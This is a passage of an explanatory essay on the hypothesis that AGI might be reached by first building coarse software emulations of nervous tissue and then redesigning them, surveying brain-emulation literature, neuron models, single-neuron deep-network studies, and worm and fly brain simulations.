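# From neural emulation to engineered general intelligence: the case for a staged path

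## What the staged path claims

The staged path is a hypothesis about how engineers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as a person in most or all kinds of thinking. They would start with a rough software copy of nervous tissue, because the brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence and software is easy to take apart and alter. Once the copy did something useful, they would replace it with a design that keeps the useful behaviour without simulating neurons, costs less to run and can be mass-produced.

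The idea of a staged path has no settled name in the literature and no founding paper. Parts of it appear in writing on brain emulation and in arguments about which kind of AGI will come first. A strong rival view is that nobody needs to copy a brain. Developers built today's large language models by training them on text, without scanning any neurons. The staged path is therefore one candidate among several, and asking which parts of it are true is more useful than accepting or rejecting it whole.

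### Neurons, synapses and wiring

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It collects input through branching fibres, and when enough input arrives within a short time, the voltage across its membrane jumps and falls back in about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike, travels down the neuron's output fibre to its junctions with other cells, called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, so the same spike can affect some neurons much more than others. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses.

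Synapses change in strength with experience, and they also appear and disappear. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity and regard them as the main way animals learn.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Anatomists published the first complete one in 1986, for *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. Making such a map destroys the brain, because researchers fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image every slice under an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out that these images carry very little molecular information, and the molecules largely determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. A connectome therefore shows how neurons are wired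 but leaves out most of the information about these properties.

A coarse neural model keeps the neurons, their connections and a simple firing rule, and leaves out most of the cell biology. In the simplest version, each unit is a point neuron, which has no shape and fires when the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. Modellers can add detail down to ion channels and single proteins, but each added level requires more data and computing. They can also leave out plasticity, which produces a frozen emulation that can react but cannot learn.

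### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguished "emulation" from "simulation", which everyday usage treats as synonyms, in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They took "emulation" from computer science, where it means one program imitating the low-level functions of another program or machine. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description.

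They also give a strict definition. Suppose a system's internal state x changes at each step according to an input I and a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if, in addition, F and f are the same rule once the two systems' states are paired one to one. A stored table with the right answer to every multiplication simulates a pocket calculator, while a program that steps through the calculator's own registers emulates it. Neither has to reproduce the voltages in the calculator's transistors. The words "at some chosen level" matter because somebody has to decide which properties are relevant.

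The strict version is too demanding for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference can grow until the copy no longer behaves like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that real brains are noisy and still work. They suggest a looser standard, under which a model's errors need only stay smaller than the noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write convincingly in the diarist's style, with the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the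 state of the diarist's brain.

This difference is decisive for preserving a person, but it may hardly matter for building a useful machine, which doesn't need a particular person's memories. The staged path aims to build a useful machine. A coarse neural model might learn, plan or recognise things well enough to be useful even if it didn't closely match any real brain.

Someone with purely practical aims might still care about causes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the diary model to do badly in situations unlike those in its text, because it never captured the structure that produced the text. If that holds generally, machinery copied from a brain should work better in new situations than an imitation of behaviour, and this is probably the best reason to start with neurons. But the example supports the general point only weakly, because one diary is very little data and a network trained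 on the writing of millions of people has far more.

### Three end points, and a route between them

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three kinds of AGI that differ in how closely they copy a brain. In whole brain emulation, researchers scan a particular person's brain and run a model built from the scan, and the model thinks much as that person does. In neuromorphic AGI, researchers study the brain and copy certain key features of its architecture, so the result only partly resembles a human brain. In de novo AGI, programmers devise the algorithms themselves. Trained networks belong in this last category, even though nobody writes their inner workings by hand, because their abilities come from training rather than from a copied brain.

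The three also require different knowledge. De novo AGI depends on computing hardware and AI research. Neuromorphic AGI and whole brain emulation both depend on hardware and neuroscience, but Eth notes that they need different kinds of neuroscience. A neuromorphic design requires more conceptual understanding of what a circuit is for and why it works, while an emulation requires more detailed knowledge and presumably more hardware to run it.

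A model of a generic human brain falls somewhere between neuromorphic AGI and whole brain emulation in Eth's scheme. Sandberg and Bostrom call it a "species generic" emulation on their scale of success if it shows the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species. An individual emulation must meet a harder test. Its activity must resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and it should retain most of the original's memories and skills.

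A generic brain seems the more natural target for building AI, since no one's identity is at stake. But an emulation of an adult engineer would already know engineering, while a generic brain would have nobody's memories and would need to learn nearly everything. Its emulation would therefore need working plasticity, and would be of very little use if frozen.

Eth's categories describe a finished AGI, whereas the staged path describes how developers reach one, so it is not a fourth category. Developers start close to the generic brain model, with a coarse model of all or part of a brain, and move further from biology with each redesign. If the redesigned system keeps recognisable features of the brain, such as its division into regions or the way its synapses learn, it is neuromorphic AGI. If it keeps only the brain's behaviour, its origin may be the only thing that distinguishes it from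 de novo AGI.

Inspecting a finished machine therefore cannot show whether the hypothesis was right. One would have to check the record of its development for a running neural model that contributed to the design. Much of what people call brain-inspired AI would not qualify, because an engineer who borrows a principle from a neuroscience paper has gone straight to a neuromorphic design without building the copy first.

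### The five premises

The hypothesis breaks down into five claims:

1. Sufficiency: a coarse neural model can produce useful behaviour.
2. Cheapness: such a model is a cheaper place to experiment than the alternatives.
3. Separability: the behaviour survives when designers drop the neural form.
4. Production pressure: use at scale rewards efficient forms that factories can make.
5. Priority: this route reaches general intelligence first, or feeds the route that does.

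"Cheap" here means cheap as a testbed, a system that people build to make changes and learn from them. A model can be cheap in this sense and still be far too expensive to sell as a product, which is roughly what the staged path would lead one to expect.

Separability resembles a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, but is stronger. Scale separation holds when large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale detail, so a summary can replace the detail. A computer's logic, for example, does not depend on the exact currents in its wires. In a brain, scale separation might allow a modeller to leave out the molecules and keep the neurons, so it bears mainly on sufficiency. Separability allows a designer to leave out the neurons too. A brain could well have scale separation at the level of the synapse and still owe its intelligence to something that only networks of spiking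 cells do well.

Of the five claims, production pressure has the least to do with brains. It applies to any product that people make in large numbers. A reader can accept it and reject the other four, so evidence for it is not evidence for the staged path. If separability were false, production pressure would still push manufacturers, but towards neuromorphic hardware (chips whose layout or signalling imitates nervous systems), and the neural form would stay.

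Even if a coarse model is sufficient, it might cost more per experiment than an ordinary trained network once scanning, parameter fitting and computing are included. Each fall in the price of training ordinary networks also makes neural models relatively more expensive, even if nothing changes in neuroscience. Conversely, a neural model may be cheap to run but never do anything that anyone wants, in which case it is only a testbed for neuroscience.

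Separability can hold without sufficiency. Intelligence might not need neurons, but every coarse model of the brain might still fail because it leaves out some cell biology that brains rely on. That would favor de novo AGI over the staged path. If sufficiency holds without separability, the neural model works but nobody can simplify it, so the copy of the brain is itself the final product.

Priority is the most demanding premise. Its stronger reading is that this route reaches AGI first. That requires sufficiency, and also separability if the redesigned system is the one that gets there. It does not strictly require cheapness, since a rich enough sponsor could pay for an expensive testbed, or production pressure, since a single machine in a laboratory could come first. Even if the other four premises were all true, priority would fail if de novo AGI arrived earlier.

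The weaker reading, that neural models contribute to whichever route wins, is much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Artificial neural networks took their name and basic unit from neuroscience long ago, and if that counts as a contribution, the premise is indisputable and predicts nothing. The premise is informative only if it means that a running neural model contributed something that theory and ordinary training had not already supplied.

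Sufficiency and separability are also in tension in practice. In their report, Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that copying a brain takes little understanding of how the whole works. A database of the parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment should be enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour. They allow that researchers could know every component and still have no insight into how the components produce intelligence. This supports sufficiency, because researchers can reproduce the behaviour before they have a theory of it, but it doesn't help with the redesign, which requires knowing what to keep. If the staged path works, it will be because a software copy permits experiments that a living brain does not, such as deleting a cell type, rerunning the same minute and comparing the results. Sandberg and Bostrom describe an emulation as an ideal test bed for neuroscience.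 It is an open question whether such experiments can turn knowledge of detail into the conceptual knowledge that Eth says a neuromorphic design needs, and much of the case for the staged path depends on the answer.

### Early statements

The 2008 roadmap contains a one-line early version of the idea. Among the reasons for taking brain emulation seriously, Sandberg and Bostrom mention that neuromorphic engineering based on partial results would be useful for pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces. They do not discuss order there or argue that AGI will come this way. Elsewhere they list AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation, which is close to doubting the strong form of priority.

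Two other passages come closer to describing a sequence of stages. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because at first nobody will have enough experience to know which elements are necessary. Two participants at the Oxford workshop similarly thought that early emulations might need detail down to protein complexes, while spiking networks and membrane electricity could mostly be enough for mature ones. As on the staged path, the first working version would be wasteful and practice would show what to cut. In these passages, though, the first version is the more detailed one, whereas developers on the staged path start with a coarse version to save money.

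The other passage is about hardware. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips that a user can rewire after manufacture. The roadmap repeats a suggestion by the neuroscientist Henry Markram that they could speed up network simulations by as much as a hundred times and serve as testing grounds for special-purpose emulation chips. Researchers would thus experiment on flexible hardware before moving to fixed hardware for use. Sandberg and Bostrom caution that dedicated hardware would be costly to develop unless it had other applications.

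By 2011 people were debating the whole sequence in online discussions of artificial brains. One advocate compared it to reverse engineering, in which an engineer may first simulate an unfamiliar circuit at a very low level to learn what it computes, then build an equivalent from better parts. On this view, a project such as Blue Brain, which simulated cortical tissue in biological detail, was a learning exercise and far too slow to be a practical design. Dedicated digital chips would follow once the principles were clear, and analogue chips would come later. The advocate said early AGI would use many of the brain's principles without being an exact simulation of its circuits.

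Critics in the discussion made two objections that remain the main ones to answer. One was that reverse engineering works on chips because human designers need circuits whose essential parts can be separated from the rest. Evolution didn't require this separation, so a neuron can use whatever messy process works, and experience with man-made computers gives little guidance on how much of that mess an engineer can discard. The advocate's view that the essential computation of the cortex was already known looks premature even now, since Zanichelli and colleagues, writing fourteen years later, still list among the field's central unresolved questions which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

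The other objection was that anyone who understood the brain well enough to build a good approximation of it would not need the approximation and could go directly to a better design. Sandberg and Bostrom's point about copying without understanding is a partial reply. If a scan and a set of local rules are enough, the copy can be built before anyone has a theory of how the brain works, and can help produce one. But this reply fits a detailed, data-driven emulation better than a coarse model, because whoever builds a coarse model has to choose what to leave out, and choosing well already takes some of the understanding the model was supposed to provide.

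## How much neural detail a model can leave out

A brain has structure at every scale from whole regions down to single molecules, and no computer could simulate all of it. The staged path works only if modellers can leave out most of that structure and still get something useful. Whether they can depends on how sensitive the brain's large-scale behaviour is to its small-scale detail.

### Lasers, computers and turbulence

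Sandberg and Bostrom explain scale separation with three physical systems. In a laser, atoms exchange energy with an oscillating electromagnetic field, which makes a few patterns of light, called modes, grow or decay. The modes obey their own equations, so a physicist can predict them accurately without following any atoms. Similarly, a computer's logic is independent of the currents in its circuits. In both cases the small and large processes run on scales of size, energy or time that differ by orders of magnitude. A turbulent fluid has no such gap. Eddies of every size affect one another, and Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating all the small-scale motion.

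That conclusion is fair for exact prediction but too strong for rough prediction. Aircraft designers routinely estimate the average forces on a wing with approximate models of turbulence, which they check against measurements. Approximate models may also be enough for brains, in which case only an emulation of a particular person would need a separation nearly as clean as the laser's.

It is unknown whether the brain has a clean separation between levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so a very small disturbance can sometimes grow until it changes behaviour. This counts against models that average over large groups of neurons. It is weaker evidence that models need molecular detail, because a spike is a large event for a single cell.

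They suggest several levels of detail at which a modeller might stop. A simple rule for how signals and synaptic strengths change could replace the chemistry of the synapse, or a model could track concentrations of molecules instead of single molecules. They think stopping at minicolumns, which are small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex, is less likely to work. Modelling down to individual atoms probably would work, but it would take an enormous amount of computing. If no level works, they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible.

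### Eleven levels of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom adapt an eleven-level scale that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. From level 4 onward, most levels keep the contents of the previous level and add smaller-scale detail.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as functional units, and the links between them |
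| 3. Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity over time |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes, firing properties and changing synaptic states |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each part of a cell |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
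| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins assemble into larger structures |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those structures sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Moving down the table takes more computing but less understanding. At level 10, a modeller needs a vast quantity of simple data, such as the type and position of each molecule, but the laws that govern molecules are well known. At level 1, the modeller needs little data but has to know what the brain's modules compute, which nobody knows.

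Most practical proposals fall between levels 3 and 6. Level 3 replaces a neuron's spikes with a number that tracks its average activity. Level 4 models the spikes and the short-lived changes that each one leaves in a synapse. Level 5 adds how spikes arise, as ion channels open and close to control the flow of charge across the membrane. Level 6 adds the chemistry that alters how those channels and synapses behave. The coarse neural models described in the staged path belong at level 4, and the simplest of them at level 3.

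In an informal poll at the workshop, participants estimated that whole brain emulation would need a model at level 4 to 6, though two were more optimistic about higher-level models. Fiala thought emulation needed at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one brain, and probably level 6 or lower to capture everything that ion channels, slower chemical signals and random synaptic release contribute. Others thought individual brains required at least level 5. These opinions came from a small group (the roadmap thanks thirteen participants by name) almost two decades ago, and they addressed a harder question than the one the staged path poses.

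### Three models of a neuron

Modellers have a range of neuron models to choose from, and three of them mark the main steps in cost. The most expensive of the three descends from equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Computing one spike with them took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. The equations treat the cell membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, and each type of ion channel as a resistor whose resistance changes:

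C dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, C its capacitance and I the incoming current. For each channel type k, gₖ is how easily current flows through the open channels, and Eₖ is the voltage at which that flow reverses. The gₖ depend on V, which makes a spike possible. A small rise in voltage opens sodium channels, and the charge they let in raises the voltage further. Then the sodium channels close, potassium channels open and the voltage drops back.

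Voltage varies along a neuron's input branches, called dendrites. Modellers therefore divide the cell into compartments short enough to have a single voltage, write equations for each one, and connect neighbouring compartments with resistors. Heavily branched cells need compartments of about ten micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of the human brain with roughly one compartment per synapse would need 10¹⁵ compartments.

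The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is much cheaper. It is a point neuron with one changing quantity, its voltage V, measured here from the resting level. Between inputs the voltage leaks away, and each spike arriving at synapse i adds that synapse's strength wᵢ:

τ dV/dt = −V, and V → V + wᵢ when a spike arrives at synapse i

When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V. Suppose the time constant τ is 20 milliseconds, each input adds 5 millivolts and the threshold is 10 millivolts above rest. The first input raises V to 5. Five milliseconds later, V has leaked to 3.9, and a second input raises it to 8.9. After another five milliseconds it has leaked to 6.9, a third input raises it to 11.9, and the neuron spikes. If the same inputs arrive 20 milliseconds apart, V reaches 5, then 6.8, then 7.5. V levels off at about 7.9 however long they continue, so the neuron never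 spikes.

This model leaves out the ion channels, so the modeller has to write in a rule for the spike instead of having it follow from the flow of charge. It also leaves out the cell's shape, treating the neuron as a point that adds up its inputs in the same way wherever they land. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* describes how, in a real dendritic tree, signals from distant branches arrive weaker and later than signals from nearby ones, and strong local input can set off a spike within a branch.

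The third model is the rate unit of artificial neural networks. Its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where each x is the activity of another unit, each w is the strength of a connection and f is a simple curve, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Because y stands for a firing rate, the model leaves out the timing of spikes. Three inputs spaced 5 milliseconds apart and three spaced 20 milliseconds apart have the same rate when averaged over a tenth of a second, so the unit responds identically to both. The integrate-and-fire neuron spiked in only one of these cases.

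Whether brains rely on that timing is disputed. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people recognise some images faster than neurons could compute an average rate, and that some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order of two spikes less than 5 milliseconds apart. They still judged that the evidence for timing being essential was incomplete. Models can also be coarser than rate units. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) describes models in which each equation covers hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. These run on an ordinary desktop computer and have helped researchers understand how activity is coordinated across the whole brain, but researchers can't use them to experiment on individual neurons.

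### Imitating one neuron with a deep network

One way to measure how much a point neuron leaves out is to find how many layers an artificial network needs to predict a real neuron's output. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel showed that a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex, requires at least two. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, the first layer corresponds to the neuron's dendrites and the second to the threshold at the cell body. Early work of this kind predicted firing rates averaged over time, which is a lenient test.

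Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, set a stricter test. They took an existing compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex, with twelve kinds of ion channel in its dendrites, and fed it random spikes at synapses all over its branches. Then they trained artificial networks to use only those input spikes to predict the cell's voltage and whether it would spike in each millisecond. The size of network needed for a good fit would indicate how complex the cell's behaviour was.

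They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) was enough to predict the neuron's spikes with a score of 0.997. The score is the chance that a network rates a millisecond containing a spike above one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers could also read the neuron's time constant from the trained weights.

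The detailed cell was much harder to reproduce. Fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, failed at every size the researchers tried. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at successive moments, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It scored 0.991 and accounted for about 95% of the variation in voltage. The version published in *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are needed and that the network also predicted the cell's responses to inputs very different from its training data. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute, ELSC, equates one cortical cell to roughly 600 to 900 artificial point neurons.

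Most of this complexity came from the NMDA receptor. Excitatory synapses in the model use two receptors for the same chemical, AMPA and NMDA. An AMPA receptor passes current whenever the chemical arrives, but an NMDA receptor passes much more if the voltage around it is already raised, and it stays active for tens of milliseconds. Its effect therefore depends on what neighbouring synapses have just done, an interaction that simple addition leaves out. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units fitted the cell as well as the seven-layer network had fitted the original. A network with a single hidden unit still failed, so other features of the cell also make it more complex than a point neuron.

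The experiment compared one model with another, so it could not reveal the effects of any feature missing from the detailed cell model. It also used random input, which may require abilities that a working brain rarely needs. ELSC does not establish which of these abilities the brain uses.

### Later work on the same cell

Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their deep network, which mimics a single neuron, as an upper bound, because a better design might do the same job with far fewer parts. They released their data so that others could look for one. Headlines equating one neuron with a deep network left out this caveat. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a later version of the network, trained by another group, and notes that the original's performance had almost levelled off by four layers.

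Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the earlier convolutional network was large because it was a poor match for how neurons work, so they built a model that resembled a neuron more closely. It keeps internal quantities that each leak away at a learned speed, much as voltage does in the integrate-and-fire model. A small network with one hidden layer combines the incoming signals with these quantities and updates them. The model reached the same standard of spike prediction with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, against roughly 10 million for the convolutional network. A variant that first adds up the signals from neighbouring synapses, as if they shared a branch, needed only about 8,000.

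The cell had 1,278 inputs, and a point neuron would have one strength for each. Going by the smallest successful model, an accurate copy of this cell takes about six times as many numbers as a point neuron, far fewer than the millions that once seemed necessary. But Spieler and colleagues still needed between 10 and 20 internal quantities for accurate prediction, where an integrate-and-fire neuron has one, and performance fell sharply when they simplified how the model combined its inputs.

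At the level of one cell, then, a model can't simply delete the detail, but it can replace it with a compact summary. Scale separation roughly predicts this, with the cut somewhere between the spiking networks of level 4 and the ion channels of level 5. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan, 2022) also fits this prediction. It found that a different type of network, trained to stand in for detailed cells, reproduced the main effects of NMDA receptors, including the extra response to two inputs that arrive close together.

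A simplified model of a human neuron may need to be larger than one of a rat neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares networks trained to imitate human and rat neurons from the upper layers of the cortex. At every network depth, predictions were less accurate for the human cell. The proposed reasons are that human dendrites are larger and branch more, and that their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. The comparison used convolutional networks of fixed width, so it shares the weakness that Spieler and colleagues exposed. Human cells are harder for this kind of network to imitate, but the gap might be much smaller with a better-matched model.

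A network of crude neurons can be useful when it is trained. Today's AI systems consist largely of simple units with no dendrites or spikes, and training sets the connection strengths, so it can compensate for what the units lack. The wiring of a copied circuit, by contrast, developed alongside neurons that respond strongly to clustered input, and it might do something quite different if every cell only adds its inputs. Dropping dendrites is therefore a much smaller risk for a developer who plans to retrain the model than for one who hopes the connectome will work as it is. But the retrained model would be less of an emulation, and it would be harder to tell how much of its ability came from the brain.

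### Leaving out plasticity

All the single-cell studies above kept synaptic strengths fixed. This may do little harm over a few seconds, because firing is much faster than most learning. In simple models, the equations for activity can be solved as if the synapses were fixed. Eduardo Caianiello named this idea the adiabatic learning hypothesis in 1961. The difference in speed is the best reason to expect an emulation with fixed synapses to react sensibly to its immediate surroundings.

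Activity and learning are only partly separable. Repeated firing can strengthen or weaken a synapse within a second or so, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect such changes to affect behaviour. Modellers can include them by adding a few quantities per synapse. In more realistic synapse models, voltage, calcium levels and synaptic strength depend on each other so closely that activity and learning are hard to treat separately.

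Freezing the synapses is plainly wrong over longer periods. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a brain emulation without synaptic change to a severely confused mind with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. It might keep a thought going for a while, because working memory may depend on self-sustaining patterns of activity. But freezing would not work for a generic brain that still has everything to learn, because it could not retain what it learned.

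Adding plasticity is difficult because there are many candidate rules and little agreement on how much chemistry they must include. The simplest come from Donald Hebb's 1949 suggestion that neurons firing together start a lasting change in their connection. Later rules depend on the exact time between two spikes, and the most detailed include more than thirty chemical substances. Biologists have linked about 200 substances to synaptic change, but Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that much of this chemistry may consist of redundant ways to do a few basic jobs, such as starting a change and maintaining it. They thought it very likely that a single strength per synapse is too simple, and that a handful of quantities would cover most of what experimenters have observed. They left open whether long-term learning also requires a model of gene expression, which responds over minutes to hours.

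Errors in a learning rule are also harder to find than errors in a neuron model. A modeller can test a firing rule against a recording that lasts seconds. A learning rule that is slightly wrong may look fine for an hour and then push thousands of synapses towards values no real brain would reach. The best way to correct it would be to track the same synapses for days, but electron microscopes, which show synapses most clearly, can image them only once.

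Engineers can get around this problem by copying the firing rules and the wiring, then training the model with a method from ordinary AI. That could produce a system that learns, but biologists couldn't use it as evidence about how brains learn. Engineers would also lose part of the reason for starting with a brain if the brain's way of learning is one of the things that makes it generally intelligent.

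### Starting coarse or starting detailed

To find out what detail a model needs, developers on the staged path would begin with the simplest model that might work and add detail when it fails. Another sensible approach is to begin with as much detail as possible and remove parts until something breaks. Sandberg and Bostrom assume this second approach when they expect early emulations to need more detail than later ones.

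Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that order, which they call "detail-first", but at first only for small animals. They propose that researchers record activity, map wiring and measure molecules in the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Modellers could then test which ingredients a faithful emulation needs. The candidates include gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons), specific proteins, non-neuronal cells called glia, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave. Work on mammals would then focus on the ingredients that had proved necessary.

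The main advantage of this order is that failures are easier to interpret. If a coarse model doesn't behave like the animal, the cause could be missing chemistry, wrong synaptic strengths or errors in the wiring map, and it is hard to tell which. Removing one part from a working model shows clearly how that part affects the model's behavior, as in the NMDA experiment, a small example of detail-first work. Spieler and colleagues could find their compact summary only because a detailed model already existed to supply the training data.

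But single cells are unusually easy to study. A detailed model of a whole brain has many more free parameters and may never work. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that quite different combinations of ion channels can produce the same activity in a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly argue that passive recordings of a whole circuit often cannot determine a model's parameters, so experimenters also have to disturb the circuit and see how it responds. A team that only wants useful behaviour can stop adding detail once that behaviour appears, rather than pursue full detail and risk spending years fitting parameters that turn out not to matter.

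The clearest evidence for starting with a coarse model would be that point neurons with measured wiring predict, nearly as well as compartment models do, how an animal's circuits respond to new stimuli and to the silencing of particular cells. The case would be stronger still if each added level of detail improved predictions less than the last. Models of the fly and worm nervous systems are the first real chance to check this.

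The case for detail-first work would be stronger if coarse models kept succeeding only on behaviour their developers had tuned them to produce, and if a molecular ingredient that nobody had suspected turned out to change behaviour outright. Even one such discovery would be a problem for coarse-first developers, because they would have had no reason to include the ingredient.

Even a clear answer in small animals might not carry over to humans. The NMDA result came from a rat cell, and the human cells proved harder to imitate, so a detail that can safely be left out of a fly model could be one that a human cortex depends on. This weakens the case for detail-first work as a guide to human brains. It matters less to someone who only wants a useful machine, because they could build on a fly-sized circuit that worked without the detail.

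## What models of whole nervous systems have shown

Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals, so tests of the sufficiency premise have to start with a worm or a fly. Models of the fly brain have been surprisingly good at what neuroscientists want from them, which is identifying the cells behind a behaviour. They have so far offered very little to engineers, who want a model that can do a job. In the most eye-catching demonstrations, it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring.

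### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of *C. elegans*, even though it has only 302 neurons and its wiring diagram dates from 1986. Part of the trouble is the diagram, which Zanichelli and colleagues point out was a composite of five animals, including a larva and a male. Later maps show that two worms of the same age can differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections.

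The usual coarse model, in which a unit fires at a threshold, also fits the worm poorly. Only a few of the worm's neurons seem to spike, and the model leaves out the graded voltages that others pass on. Many signals also travel outside synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that a neuron can release to act on cells it doesn't touch, and no simulation of the worm yet includes them. In work that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head while they recorded the others, covering 23,433 pairs. Because of signalling outside the synapses, signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict.

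OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm, from its ion channels to its moving body. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the developers had to infer many values from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl in a basic way, but it can't learn or follow a chemical or temperature gradient. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm's nervous system gets no feedback from its movement.

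BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes that loop by connecting 136 of the worm's neurons to a soft body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. It models the neurons in detail, with compartments less than two micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. The simulated worm moves towards a chemical in realistic zigzags. When the developers removed the neurons' branches, or the connections between neurons, the network's activity broke down and the worm no longer moved forward properly. So the wiring contributes something, but an optimisation procedure set the strengths of the connections by adjusting them until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The developers checked only five neurons against electrical recordings and extended the values to the rest by grouping neurons by function.

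None of this is much evidence about coarse models, because BAAIWorm is very detailed. It does show that a small nervous system is not necessarily easy to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe work by Simeon and colleagues (2024), who tried to avoid biophysics altogether by training ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend holds, predictions nine times as long would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

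### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but its best-known model is far simpler. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons as identical leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons. They calculated the strength of each connection by counting its synapses in FlyWire, a connectome of the adult fly brain, and multiplying the count by a constant. They made the result negative for connections from inhibitory neurons. Electron microscope images don't directly show which neurons are inhibitory, so the researchers relied on a machine-learning program that predicts each neuron's transmitter.

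The researchers took the threshold, the time constants and the other electrical values from earlier work on flies. That left the constant, 0.275 millivolts per synapse, as the only free parameter. A resting neuron fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts, which, by the model's equations, requires spikes arriving together through about 160 excitatory synapses. They chose the constant so that a strong sugar signal would drive one motor neuron, MN9, at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the mouthpart that a hungry fly extends when it tastes sugar.

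Nothing in the model learns, and every neuron stays silent until someone stimulates part of the network. To imitate the taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues sent random spikes into the sugar-sensing neurons at a chosen rate and recorded which other neurons fired. Between 45 and 455 did, depending on the rate. They then stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons alone to see whether it would drive MN9. Next, they turned the sugar signal back on and silenced the same neurons one at a time. The two tests identified 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding, 14 of which also seemed necessary for it. Running the same experiment on 200 neurons in live flies would take an enormous amount of work.

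Earlier studies of live flies had identified ten types of neuron in this circuit. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could drive MN9, as in the animal. The model was less accurate about which neurons the fly needs. Experiments had found five, but in the model, silencing had a large enough effect for only three of them.

Tests of a model are more convincing when nobody knows the answer in advance. Ir94e taste neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and biologists had suggested that activating them attracts flies. In the model, activating them suppressed feeding, though less than bitter taste did, and a strong enough sugar signal could overcome the suppression. Shiu and colleagues then bred flies in which light activates these neurons. The light made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water, but they still responded to strong sugar water. When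 light activated the bitter-sensing neurons instead, flies responded to neither.

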